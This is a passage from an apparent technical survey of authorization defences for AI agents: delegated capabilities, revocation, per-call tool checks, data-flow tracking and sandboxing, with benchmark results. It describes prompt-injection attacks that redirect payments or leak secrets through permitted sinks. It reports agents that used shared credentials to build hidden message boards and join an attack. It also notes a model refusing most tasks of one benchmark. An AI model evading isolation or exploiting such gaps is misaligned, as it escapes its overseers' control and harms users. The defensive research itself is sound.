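- labels(*c*) ⊆ labels(*p*), operations(*c*) ⊆ operations(*p*) and sinks(*c*) ⊆ sinks(*p*).
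- depth(*c*) < depth(*p*).
- *p* is still active and its depth is above zero.

For each action, the monitor checks that the agent holds the capability and that the purpose, operation, labels and sink fall within the grant. It also checks that nobody has revoked the capability or any capability it came from, back to the user's original grant. It refuses the action if any check fails.

In the example, the worker can send the summary to the user but not to the outside address, because that address isn't among its sinks. Neither the worker nor the orchestrator can create an agent that reaches the address, because neither one's grant includes it. If the user cancels, the monitor revokes the orchestrator's capability and every capability below it. A worker that resumes later from a queue can no longer send anything, including the summary to the user.

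*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) has a stricter version of these rules, in which a child's token must have exactly the same action and resource as its parent's, and only the number of calls, the lifetime and the depth can shrink. This is simple to check, but an orchestrator with permission to read a folder cannot give a child agent permission to read just one file in it. The system rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session, though Suresh and Gao did not test attackers who adapt to the defence. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes narrowing authority at every handover as an intuition shared by a few early sources and not yet a settled consensus.

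### Tests with hijacked agents

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard on five office tasks: sorting email, scheduling, summarising a contract, reviewing code and following up with a customer. They put hostile instructions in three places (a tool's output, shared memory and a message from another agent) to try to cause each of the three failures. This gave 45 attacks, each paired with a legitimate version of the task, so a monitor that refused everything would fail half the test.

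With scripted requests, DelegateGuard blocked all 45 attacks and allowed all 45 legitimate actions. As Tran-Truong and colleagues acknowledge, this shows only that the code follows its rules, because every attack was a request for something outside the grant. They then gave the hostile content to two small open models, in a test where no real tool carried out the models' requests. Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 44, and DelegateGuard blocked every one. Stronger models would probably propose fewer attacks, but DelegateGuard's decision does not depend on the model.

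In a longer test, Qwen worked through the tasks over several turns and could try again after a refusal. Data leaked in 38 of 45 attacked runs (84.4%) without the monitor and in 9 of 45 (20%) with it. All 45 legitimate runs finished with the monitor on. In one case, the monitor refused to let the model send data to the outside address, and refused again when the model retried.

All nine leaks came from the code-review task. In that task, the worker posts comments in a repository that outsiders can read, and the attack makes it include details of an undisclosed security flaw. The rate of 0.20 therefore reflects the share of benchmark tasks that have a public sink, which is one in five. In a further set of 84 attacks on tasks with public sinks, 36 got through, but none did when the researchers modelled every permitted sink as internal.

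They also wrote 26 attacks with knowledge of the monitor's rules. Most stay within the granted authority, for example by leaving off a data label or passing a secret through another agent's memory. The results for five defences were as follows:

| Defence | Leaks in 26 attacks | Legitimate tasks blocked, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 |
| Static allowlist of sinks | 3 | 0 |
| Rules on which labels may reach which sinks | 3 | 0 |
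| Output filter | 0 | 4 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 |

DelegateGuard was no better than a fixed allowlist of sinks at stopping leaks, but it stopped all ten of the other cases, which the allowlist permitted. A worker acted after cancellation in five of these cases and sent the wrong data to a permitted sink in the other five.

The wrong-data result depends on accurate labels. In DelegateGuard's design, the software that fetches data attaches the labels, but in the tests of the 26 attacks, the monitor relied on labels that the agent declared. An agent that omitted a label could presumably send the wrong data to any sink in its grant.

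The original grant matters even more. A trusted component called the adapter creates it from the user's task, using templates in the prototype. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside web address to this grant as a convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded, and only those that followed a cancellation still failed. The successful attacks included attempts to widen authority, because the parent already had the address and passing it on didn't count as widening. Some other mistakes blocked legitimate work instead, such as leaving out permission to transmit, which stopped all 45 legitimate actions.

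### Leaks through a permitted public sink

The code-review leaks are an instance of a general limit, which Tran-Truong and colleagues state as Proposition 1. Suppose a monitor decides each action from its holder *h*, purpose *p*, operation *o*, labels *L*, sink *s* and chain of grants, and ignores the content and amount of data. Then for any sink that is both permitted and visible to outsiders, the monitor will permit some run that sends an arbitrary secret there. The proof is short:

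1. Take a permitted public sink, such as the repository's comments. The monitor allows an agent to post a harmless comment there, with some particular values of *h*, *p*, *o*, *L* and *s*.
2. Replace the text of the comment with a secret and leave those values and the chain of grants unchanged.
3. The monitor ignores the text, so it has the same information as before and makes the same decision. It allows the comment.
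4. Anyone who can read the repository can now read the secret.

The proposition also applies to allowlists and to any attribute-based rule that ignores a message's text. Its weakest point is step 2, which assumes that the secret can have the same labels as the harmless comment. If labels reliably followed the data, a grant could keep anything marked as embargoed out of public comments. But the reviewer has to read the embargoed code to do its job, so all its comments might inherit that label. Someone would then have to judge a comment's content to declare it safe to publish.

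Tran-Truong and colleagues therefore propose combining capabilities with a check on content, such as an output filter. The filter in their test blocked any message containing a marker they had planted in the secret data. It stopped every leak but also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks, because those tasks are supposed to deliver confidential data to someone. The contract summary, for instance, contains confidential clauses and goes to the user who asked for it, but the filter doesn't take the recipient into account.

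Applying the filter only to public sinks would have avoided these four errors, since the data was going to users or internal systems. Tran-Truong and colleagues recommend combining the two checks but leave that to future work. Filtering would also be harder in practice, because real secrets contain no planted marker and a model can reword them.

### Cancelling work that has already spread

Revoking everything below a grant works well when each agent has only one source of authority, but several agents may share a specialist. If a scheduling agent and a billing agent both authorize the same records agent, and the scheduling agent withdraws its permission, the records agent should still be able to work for the billing agent.

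Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define which agents should lose authority when someone withdraws a single delegation *e* from a network of delegations *G*:

T(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

These are the agents that a trusted starting point can reach through some chain of delegations before the withdrawal but not after it. In runs of LangGraph, a framework for building agents, this rule kept the shared agent authorized in all 320 withdrawals where that agent still had another valid source of authority, while revoking everything below the withdrawn delegation cut it off every time. The runs repeated 25 set-ups 20 times each, so there were far fewer than 320 independent cases.

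The opposite error occurs when a revocation stops at an organization's boundary. In all 880 tests where authority crossed such a boundary, some agents kept permissions they should have lost when the revocation was confined to one organization. DelegateGuard can avoid the shared-agent problem by giving the records agent a separate capability from each source, provided the agent uses the right one for each job.

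The monitor must also record how each agent got its permissions. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, compare two histories. In one, an organization authorizes agent 1, which authorizes agent 2. In the other, the organization also authorizes agent 2 directly. Each agent has the same permissions in both histories, but if the organization withdraws agent 1's grant, agent 2 should lose access only in the first. Choi and colleagues prove that for *N* agents, even a complete table of who can reach whom may leave *N*(*N* − 1)/2 relevant yes-or-no facts undetermined, or 45 for ten agents.

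A short summary in a model's memory is a poor substitute for the full record. GPT-5.6 answered correctly for both versions in 30 of 32 pairs when it had the complete history, but in none when it had a 256-token extract, because the extracts for the two versions were identical.

Work already under way is harder to stop. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six widely used agent frameworks and found that none fully prevented a run from having further effects after the user paused or cancelled it or it timed out. For example, a tool running in its own thread could finish its action after the user saw that the run was cancelled.

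Revocation may also fail to stop a job that has already left the framework. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case in which the user cancels, the token stops working and the program exits, but an outside queue has already accepted a job that another worker will carry out. DelegateGuard would stop that worker only if its action still went through the monitor.

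Zhu and Wang's solution gives each original grant a version number. To cancel, a system retires the current version, makes every service involved refuse requests under it, and accounts for every message in transit. In their tests, an already scheduled action still went through if the system only cancelled the task or only retired the version. It failed once the receiving service also refused the old version. If a service cannot provide the necessary evidence, the system reports the result as "indeterminate" instead of assuming that the work has stopped. The method cannot undo an email that has already been sent.

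Revoking an agent's permissions also doesn't remove the output it has already passed to other agents. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) ran a smart-home assistant whose schedule contained a corrupted entry. When they blocked the schedule at its source 15 seconds after the assistant started, an average of 13 wrong lamp commands per run still got through. Their system, which records what each agent reads, traced the bad data to the assistant and blocked all of these commands. By default, it also stopped the assistant from answering users.

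Zhan and colleagues cite a much larger incident from July 2026. During OpenAI's internal security evaluations, agents that were supposed to be isolated shared legitimate credentials for a package repository and used it as a message board. After the experiments were halted and the repository was wiped, new agents built another board within two days. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on it, and about 700 of them then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

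### Requirements for an untrusted model

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, assume that an attacker controls everything an agent's model writes. Even then, the agent must not exceed the authority delegated to it, a stolen credential must not work elsewhere, and the logs must show who authorized each action. From this they derive eight requirements, and they rate nine existing standards against them:

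| Requirement | Fully met by | Partly met by |
|---|---|---|
| Every permission traces back to a person's grant | Token exchange, macaroons, Biscuit | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, SPIFFE, MCP |
| Each handover can only narrow permissions | Macaroons, Biscuit | OAuth 2.1, token exchange |
| A token works only for its holder | SPIFFE, mutual TLS, DPoP | Macaroons, Biscuit, MCP |
| Credentials expire quickly | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, SPIFFE, MCP | Macaroons, Biscuit |
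| Keys and secrets change automatically | SPIFFE | None |
| Revocation promptly reaches every enforcement point | None | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, SPIFFE, macaroons, Biscuit |
| A complete record reveals any tampering | None | OpenID Connect, OAuth 2.1, token exchange, Biscuit, MCP |
| Software outside the model makes the decisions | OAuth 2.1, macaroons, Biscuit | MCP |

OpenID Connect is a login standard, and SPIFFE gives each running program a cryptographic identity. In mutual TLS, both ends of a connection prove their identities with certificates. No standard meets all eight requirements, and none fully provides revocation or audit.

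Dantuluri and Sundi based the ratings on their own reading of the specifications, and some are debatable. They give macaroons full marks for tracing, which seems generous because a basic macaroon does not record who added each restriction. They give MCP no credit for revocation in their table of standards, but partial credit in another table in the same paper.

They also examined three agent frameworks, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found that none meets any of the requirements by default, which agrees with Mellafe Zuvic's audit of an overlapping set of frameworks. To fill the gap, they wrote a broker, a small program that sits between agents and tools. At each handover, it exchanges the agent's token for a narrower, short-lived one that works only for the next agent. It then checks every tool call against that token.

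The main test used 2,000 random delegations in an artificial environment with 8,100 possible actions. When the agents shared one broad token, a compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100. With the broker, it could reach a mean of 1.5, which is just the average size of the tasks the test generated. The test shows that the broker enforces narrow limits, but not that anyone could define real tasks so narrowly. A larger environment would not increase a sub-agent's reach, because that depends only on its task.

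In another test, the broker rejected all 200,000 forged tokens. A stolen token still worked if the attacker could impersonate its holder, so the protection depends on reliably checking each program's identity. None of these tests used a live model. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI and present its commercial product, LLM Shield, as a real-world application of the same principles. The results come from a separate demonstration program that they have not released.

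### Limits on combinations of actions

An agent with permission to read confidential files and to send outside email can leak the files without exceeding either permission. *Bounded Agents* addresses this by keeping a record of what agents have done during a session. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, defines an agent's scope as S = (R, A, D, X), where R is the set of resources, A the types of action, D the classes of data and X the forbidden combinations of actions. When one agent delegates to another, the system combines the first agent's scope with the limits for the second agent's role:

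S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

An agent can therefore pass on access only to resources, actions and data it may use itself, and the next agent inherits all of its forbidden combinations and may be given more. The system also sets budgets, including for cost and irreversible actions. Whatever earlier agents have used counts against each new agent's budget, so an agent cannot reset a budget by delegating.

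Before each action, software outside the model makes six checks:

1. The agent has a verified identity in the chain.
2. The action is within its scope and budget and does not complete a forbidden combination.
3. The request belongs to this task and this version of the policy.
4. A high-impact action has an approval that covers its exact details.
5. The system can record the action in its log.
6. The action fits the purpose declared at the start of the session.

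Muruaga proves two theorems about this design. First, an agent can never affect more resources than the agent that delegated to it. Second, no permitted sequence of actions can produce a harmful outcome that requires two types of action, provided that X contains at least one necessary pair for every such outcome and the system decides on actions one at a time. When an agent attempts the second action of a pair, the first is already on record, so the system blocks the second.

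The second theorem is only as useful as the list of forbidden pairs. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of prompt injections, the full list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. With one pair missing, 39.9 percent succeeded. The main results with the full list were as follows:

| Attack | Success without the system | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, stealing data | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
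| AgentDojo, sending data out | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The InjecAgent tests used no live model, so their figures show only whether the rules would permit the attacker's call. For AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents carry out everyday tasks, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate tool call. This tests the system regardless of whether the model would have resisted the attack, but it doesn't test the system against an attacker who adjusts to refusals.

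In separate AgentDojo runs, the protection reduced the share of user tasks completed by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person approved high-impact actions, and by 13.9 points when the system refused them. A ban on combinations could stop the code-review leak without inspecting any text, by forbidding public comments after the agent has read embargoed code, but it would also forbid every harmless comment from then on. An attacker can also evade the ban by having the agent read a file in one session and send it in another, because the system starts a new history for each session.

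Most of the attacks that still succeeded on AgentDojo used the same type of action as the user's task, such as creating a calendar event. The direct-harm attacks that succeeded on InjecAgent needed only one action, which was within the agent's scope. To stop these attacks, a system would have to check the details of each call.

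## Checking each tool call before it runs

A support assistant that handles refunds needs the refund tool, so its owner cannot prevent bad refunds by taking the tool away. Developers choose which tools the model can use when they set up the agent. Then, each time the model tries to issue a refund, software has to decide whether to allow it for that order and amount. Mellafe Zuvic calls the choice of tools "capability gating" and the decision about a single call "per-call authorization".

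### What three frameworks check by default

In a June 2026 audit, Mellafe Zuvic examined the public source code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. LangChain and LlamaIndex are general frameworks for building agents, and Stripe's toolkit connects agents to its payment service. All of them let developers choose which tools a model can use, but by default none checks each call's arguments against a policy and blocks calls that violate it.

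LangChain's code looks up the tool that the model named, usually checks the format of the arguments, and runs the tool. Developers can attach functions that observe each call, but these can't reliably block it. LlamaIndex works much the same way. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, the model gets an error message and nobody gets a security alert. Stripe's toolkit lets a developer limit the types of action and the scope of the payment key. Within those limits, it passes on whatever amount, customer and payment reference the model supplies.

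These findings apply to the defaults in particular versions of the code. Developers can add their own checks, and LangChain offers an optional component that pauses for a person's approval. Stripe's remote MCP server may also run checks that aren't in the public code. But a developer who assumes the framework handles authorization will end up with no authorization checks.

### ScopeGate and the changed payout account

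ScopeGate, Mellafe Zuvic's solution, is a small program between the model and its tools. Suppose an injected email steers an agent into changing the account that receives a shop's income. The model requests the tool "update_payout_account" with the account "acct_ATTACKER_999", but the shop's policy lists only "acct_MERCHANT_001" as verified. ScopeGate has five stages:

| Stage | What a call needs to pass | The payout request |
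|---|---|---|
| Scope | The policy lists the tool | Passes |
| Authorization | Every restricted argument has a permitted value | Refused, because the account is not on the list |
| Money ceiling | Any payment or refund is a finite amount within the limit | Not reached |
| Idempotency | Where the policy requires it, the call has a trusted key that helps prevent repeats | Not reached |
| Default deny | The call passed every earlier stage without an error | Not reached |

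In a test with LangChain's real code and a simulated merchant, the account changed only when ScopeGate was absent. The test used a fixed request instead of a live model so that anyone could reproduce it.

The list of verified accounts must come from outside the model. If the model could add to it, an email that corrupted the request could corrupt the list too. Mellafe Zuvic therefore bars model output from every part of the policy, including drafts written before the agent is deployed. That would rule out the model-written Cedar policies described earlier.

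ScopeGate allowed none of a fixed set of 48 requests designed to get past it, which included altered spellings, values of the wrong type and missing keys. These tests had exposed a bug in an earlier prototype, which accepted a payment whose amount was NaN, a special value meaning "not a number". NaN never counts as greater than another number, so a check that rejected only amounts above the limit let the payment through.

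In a second test, the model GLM-5.2 played the attacker for 40 rounds and received the reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorized requests, and ScopeGate refused them all. Nine other attempts were malformed, and two were harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed. In a separate test, ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls.

These are small tests that ScopeGate's own creator designed, and a longer attack might find another bug like the one with NaN. A policy that limits only the amount is also too broad, because it still allows a refund on a stranger's order, as the Cedar refund rule did. The shop could prevent this by having its ticket system put only the customer's own order on the list at the start of each session.

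### A token for each request

AGENTCAP, which Suresh and Gao published in November 2026, combines per-call checks with capabilities. An agent normally holds credentials that work for a whole session. Under AGENTCAP, it must get a short-lived token before a tool will run:

1. The model requests a tool call and declares an intent from a fixed list, such as "pay_bill".
2. A wrapper around the agent's MCP connection sends the request to a policy engine, which is the decision point.
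3. If the request meets the policy's conditions, the engine issues a signed token.
4. A gateway, which is the enforcement point, checks the token and forwards the call to the tool.

The policy engine issues a token only if all seven of these conditions hold:

- The agent is not under a complete ban for earlier suspicious behaviour.
- The tool is in the policy's catalogue.
- Sensitive arguments come from acceptable sources.
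- The policy permits the declared intent for this tool.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent holds a valid token for every step that must come first.
- The new token would not complete a forbidden combination with others in the session.

The token identifies the agent, session, action, resource and declared intent. It also contains its own identifier, the agent's trust score, its issue and expiry times, and the number of calls it permits. The remaining fields list required earlier steps and forbidden combinations, and refer to the log entry for the decision.

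Before forwarding a call, the gateway verifies the signature and makes sure the token has not expired, run out of calls or been revoked. It also checks that the agent, action and resource match the request. The token has no field for the call's arguments. For a payment, the engine checks the recipient before it issues the token, and AGENTCAP then relies on the wrapper to send that same recipient to the tool.

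Suresh and Gao give this rule for transferring money:

| Field | Value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| action | write | The token permits a change, not just reading |
| resource | bank_account/transfers | It covers transfers only |
| intent | pay_bill or send_payment | The model must declare one of these purposes |
| trust | at least 0.8 | Less trusted agents cannot get the token |
| requires | get_balance | The agent must already hold a token for checking the balance |
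| ttl (lifetime) | 30 seconds | The token soon expires |
| budget | 1 | It permits one transfer |
| deny_groups | financial_write | The policy can forbid combining this group with others |
| bound_params | recipient | The engine checks where the recipient came from |

The model supplies the declared intent, so Suresh and Gao do not treat it as proof of good faith. It only stops an agent from taking a token issued for one purpose and using it for another.

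Forbidden combinations work much like Muruaga's, but they apply to the permissions an agent holds rather than the actions it has taken. Such rules can interact badly, so AGENTCAP includes a program that analyses the policy before it is used. For a customer-service policy with eight capabilities, the analysis showed that no agent could ever delete a customer, because the rule on earlier steps conflicted with a forbidden combination.

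### A trust score that falls

AGENTCAP gives each agent a trust score between 0 and 1, starting at 0.8 by default. An anomaly, which can be a refused request or a completed call that other software flags as suspicious, reduces the score by 30 percent. Three anomalies in a row have this effect:

| Anomaly | New score | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.560 | No tokens revoked |
| Second | 0.560 × 0.7 = 0.392 | The agent loses permission to change anything |
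| Third | 0.392 × 0.7 = 0.274 | The agent loses all permissions |

Suresh and Gao call the last step sandboxing, although it withdraws tokens and does not confine the agent's process.

The money-transfer rule requires a score of 0.8, so with the default settings a single anomaly would stop an agent from making payments. The anomaly could be an honest mistake, such as requesting a transfer before checking the balance. Each normal outcome closes only 1 percent of the gap between the score and 1, so the agent would then need 79 normal outcomes to get back to 0.8.

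Suresh and Gao tried 23 settings. Depending on the setting, agents lost all permissions after one to ten anomalies. Each trial included only one legitimate request, so the trials provide little evidence of how often the score would interfere with ordinary work.

### AgentDojo and InjecAgent

Researchers often test such systems on two public benchmarks. The first, *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), simulates an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. An agent gets one of 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill described in a file. In the attack tests, something the agent reads during the task also contains an attacker's goal, such as sending money to another account. Pairing the user tasks with the attack goals within each environment gave 629 cases in the original version and 949 in the version Suresh and Gao used.

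Ordinary code then inspects the simulated mailbox or bank account to check whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attack did. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because the injected text might mislead it too.

*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) is simpler. It combines 17 user requests with 62 attacker instructions to make 1,054 cases. Thirty of the instructions cause direct harm, such as unlocking the user's front door, and 32 steal data. The benchmark gives the agent a prepared tool response that contains the attack and records what the agent does next, rather than having it carry out a whole task.

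Both benchmarks come with fixed attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues warned that a defence can easily stop particular attacks without being robust, and they designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add adaptive attacks. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) later found in *AutoDojo* that fixed tests often greatly overstate how well a defence works, especially when the user's request makes the agent's choice of action depend on what it reads.

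### How AGENTCAP performed

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AGENTCAP | With it | Fall in clean tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 3.9 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 2.0 points |

Clean tasks are those without an attack. The falls on AgentDojo equal three and seven of its 97 tasks. InjecAgent had no clean tasks, so Suresh and Gao built 51. With AGENTCAP, GPT-4o completed two fewer of these and GPT-5.4 one fewer. Suresh and Gao ran each test only once, so chance may explain part of these small differences, but it is unlikely to explain the much larger falls in attack success.

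They also used GPT-4o on AgentDojo to compare AGENTCAP with Progent, in which the model writes a policy for each task. Attacks succeeded about as often against both systems, but Progent completed 68.04 percent of clean tasks, while AGENTCAP completed 78.35 percent. Under attack, Progent completed 59.64 percent and AGENTCAP 74.88 percent. Progent often limited arguments to values that the model had predicted from the request, which blocked legitimate calls with other values. Progent updates its policy during each task, but this evidently did not solve the problem.

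The comparison favours AGENTCAP because Suresh and Gao knew every task the agent would get, whereas a company writing a standing policy has to guess what the tasks will be. They wrote AGENTCAP's policies by hand from the tool descriptions and the benchmark's user tasks, and did not change them once testing began. They also did not test AGENTCAP against attackers who adapt to it. Ma and colleagues' adaptive attacks weakened four of five defences that had stopped nearly all fixed attacks on an agent using GPT-4o-mini, but did not weaken the fifth, Progent.

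With GPT-4o, three kinds of attack still got past AGENTCAP. Some aimed only to change the agent's written answer, so there was no tool call to block. Others changed an argument that the policy didn't protect. In the rest, the policy protected the argument, but the attacker's value arrived through a field that nobody had labelled as untrusted. Better policies could stop the attacks on arguments, but not the ones that change only the answer.

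### Where an argument came from

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay Ana 50 dollars, and the agent first reads the user's recent transactions. One of them contains an instruction to pay the money into another account. If the agent follows it, the resulting request uses a permitted tool and has a valid intent and a normal amount. The only sign of the attack is that the recipient's account number came from the transaction record rather than from the user.

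AGENTCAP tracks which values have appeared in trusted sources, such as the user's request, and which in untrusted ones. If a payment's recipient appears only in untrusted text, AGENTCAP blocks the payment. This would also block a request to pay a bill when the account number appears only in the bill itself, unless the policy's author marks that part of the bill as trusted.

Matching values also cannot show which text influenced the model. If the user mentions two accounts, either one passes the check, even if an injected instruction caused the model to switch them. Other systems track data from the moment a tool returns it.

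### CaMeL

CaMeL, a 2025 design whose creators include two of AgentDojo's, separates planning from reading. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain, it uses a pattern that Simon Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but never the data that the tools return. It writes a short program for the whole task. If Ines asks for a summary of the latest complaint to go to her manager, the program might be:

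```
complaint = read_latest_complaint()
summary   = ask_quarantined_model("Summarise this", complaint)
send_email(to="manager@shop.example", body=summary)
```

A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the complaint and writes the summary. An interpreter runs the program. If the complaint contains an instruction to email the customer list to a stranger, the quarantined model may follow it and write a bad summary, but the program has no step that emails a stranger.

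The interpreter also records which data each value depends on and can check this record before every tool call. For example, a policy might block an email based on private data if the recipient isn't allowed to read that data. This protects against attacks that change the values in a program without changing the program itself.

The main drawback is that the privileged model has to plan without seeing any data. If a file turns out to refer to another file, an ordinary agent can open that one too, but CaMeL can do so only if the program already allowed for it. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the cost on two benchmarks in which several agents share the work. AssetOpsBench covers the management of industrial equipment, and MultiAgentDojo is their own adaptation of AgentDojo. They gave each agent its own CaMeL and set no data policies. The shares of clean tasks completed were:

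| Model | AssetOpsBench, without CaMeL | With CaMeL | MultiAgentDojo, without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 MultiAgentDojo tasks, possibly because it recognised the benchmark as a security test, and its figures for that benchmark exclude those tasks. Stronger models generally lost fewer points, presumably because they write better programs, though Fable 5 still lost 21 points on AssetOpsBench.

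The average attack success rate on MultiAgentDojo fell from 12.9 percent to 0.2 percent. The few remaining attacks succeeded because text that one agent had treated as untrusted became part of another agent's instructions. When the researchers also kept instructions and data separate between agents, no attacks succeeded.

Data policies can also stop an agent from completing legitimate tasks. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. Turning the policies on cut the share of clean tasks completed from 66.7 to 37.5 percent with GPT-5.2, and from 70.8 to 37.5 percent with MiMo-v2.5. There are only 16 banking tasks, so these figures are rough, but the fall is large. Many of the tasks require using data from an untrusted file in a payment or another sensitive action, which the policies forbid. CaMeL was also much slower than defences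 that only filter text or adjust the prompt, according to *ToolFence* (2026).

Garby and colleagues built Randori, an agent whose planning model can approve certain uses of untrusted data before seeing any. With its checks always on, Randori completed 75 percent of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded across three models. The approvals let Randori do useful work that the checks would otherwise block, but an attacker might exploit each exception.

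### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES uses an ordinary agent loop in which the model chooses one step at a time, so it can change course as it learns more. FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025). An integrity label marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it.

When the agent combines data, the result gets the stricter labels. If either source is untrusted, so is the result. If Ana, Ben and Carol may read one document and Ben, Carol and Dev may read another, only people on both lists may read a text based on both:

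{Ana, Ben, Carol} ∩ {Ben, Carol, Dev} = {Ben, Carol}

FIDES can check a tool call against two policies before it runs. The first allows an action with serious consequences only if no untrusted data influenced it. The second allows the agent to send data only to people who are permitted to read it. The policies can treat a call's arguments differently, for example by requiring the recipient of a message, but not the text, to be trusted.

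If FIDES used only labels, an agent's whole prompt would count as untrusted once the agent had read a stranger's email, and FIDES would block every important action from then on. FIDES therefore stores the email in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to a tool without seeing what is in it.

Sometimes the model needs to know something about the contents. If a user asks it to check three emails for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar, it can proceed like this:

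1. Fetch the emails, which FIDES stores in variables.
2. Ask a quarantined model whether they contain a meeting request, with only "yes" or "no" as possible answers.
3. Look at the answer.
4. If it is "yes", have the quarantined model put the meeting's details into another variable.
5. Pass that variable to the calendar tool.

The answer in step 3 depends on untrusted text, but a single yes or no cannot carry an attacker's instructions. A policy can therefore let the agent act on the answer. An attacker could still cause a false "yes" and put a fake meeting on the calendar.

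Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, though without restricting the quarantined model's answers in this way. The shares of clean tasks completed, averaged over five runs, were:

| Environment | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with labels and policies | FIDES with policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
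| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Across the four environments, FIDES reduced the average from about 84 percent to 50 percent. Hiding data in variables worked better than using labels and policies alone, except in travel, where the policies allow many tools to run on untrusted data. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o's trouble with variables. With the policy checks off, using variables lowered the score by 23.7 points with GPT-4o but only 6.3 points with o1, a stronger model. Both models are now old, so current ones might lose less.

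With the policies on, no attack achieved a forbidden result. AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues examined them by hand and concluded that none broke the policies. The labels helped FIDES somewhat, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. A company would have to label its data without knowing where an attack would appear.

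### What tracking data adds

A permission check can determine whether the assistant may email a certain address. If the software also attaches labels that travel with the data, it can determine whether the address came from the user or from a stranger's email, and whether the message contains anything its recipient may not read. The software could also use these labels to stop the code-review leaks that DelegateGuard missed, though it might block some harmless comments too.

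Complete tracking is hard. Garby and colleagues found cases in which CaMeL's interpreter lost track of a dependency and treated a value as safer than it was. Costa and colleagues designed FIDES not to track what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of actions. For example, if the assistant emails a manager only about customers who owe money, the email reveals the debt whatever its text contains. They accept this gap because closing it would block most actions after an agent had read anything secret.

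Some attacks defeat both methods. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, but the attacker has replaced the file's contents. Both successful attacks on Randori were of this kind. Because the user told the agent to follow the file, a label-based check can block the attack only by refusing every payment based on such a file, including genuine ones. To tell a false bill from a real one, someone would have to confirm it with the supplier or check it against an order.

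Neither method can guarantee that a summary is accurate or that a permitted refund is deserved. They also control only the calls that pass through them, so an agent that can run its own commands may be able to reach the same services another way.

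## Sandboxing the agent's process

Suppose the shop also has a coding agent that maintains its website. ScopeGate checks every call to the agent's refund tool, but the agent can also run shell commands, and the key for the payment service is in a settings file on the same computer. If an injected instruction leads the agent to write a script that uses the key, the refund request goes straight to the payment service, bypassing ScopeGate. In *The Agent Access Model*, a paper from the internet company Cloudflare, Silverlock argues that even perfect checks on tool calls are useless if the agent can still open any network connection.

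A sandbox blocks these other routes by limiting the files, network addresses and system functions available to a process and to every program it starts. The shop could keep the settings file out of the coding agent's sandbox and block the sandbox's connections to the payment service. The refund tool would run outside the sandbox and hold the key, so the agent could request a refund only through ScopeGate.

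The check on tool calls is still necessary because the harness can distinguish a request to view an order from a request to refund it, whereas network controls usually reveal only where a connection goes. Silverlock recommends keeping the two controls as independent as possible, so that a bug in one does not disable the other.

A sandbox also works against attacks that look like ordinary user requests. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a harmful prompt that looked like routine work. Claude sent login credentials to an outside address in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so the model's defences had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on file access and outgoing connections would have stopped the attack.

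### Kinds of sandbox

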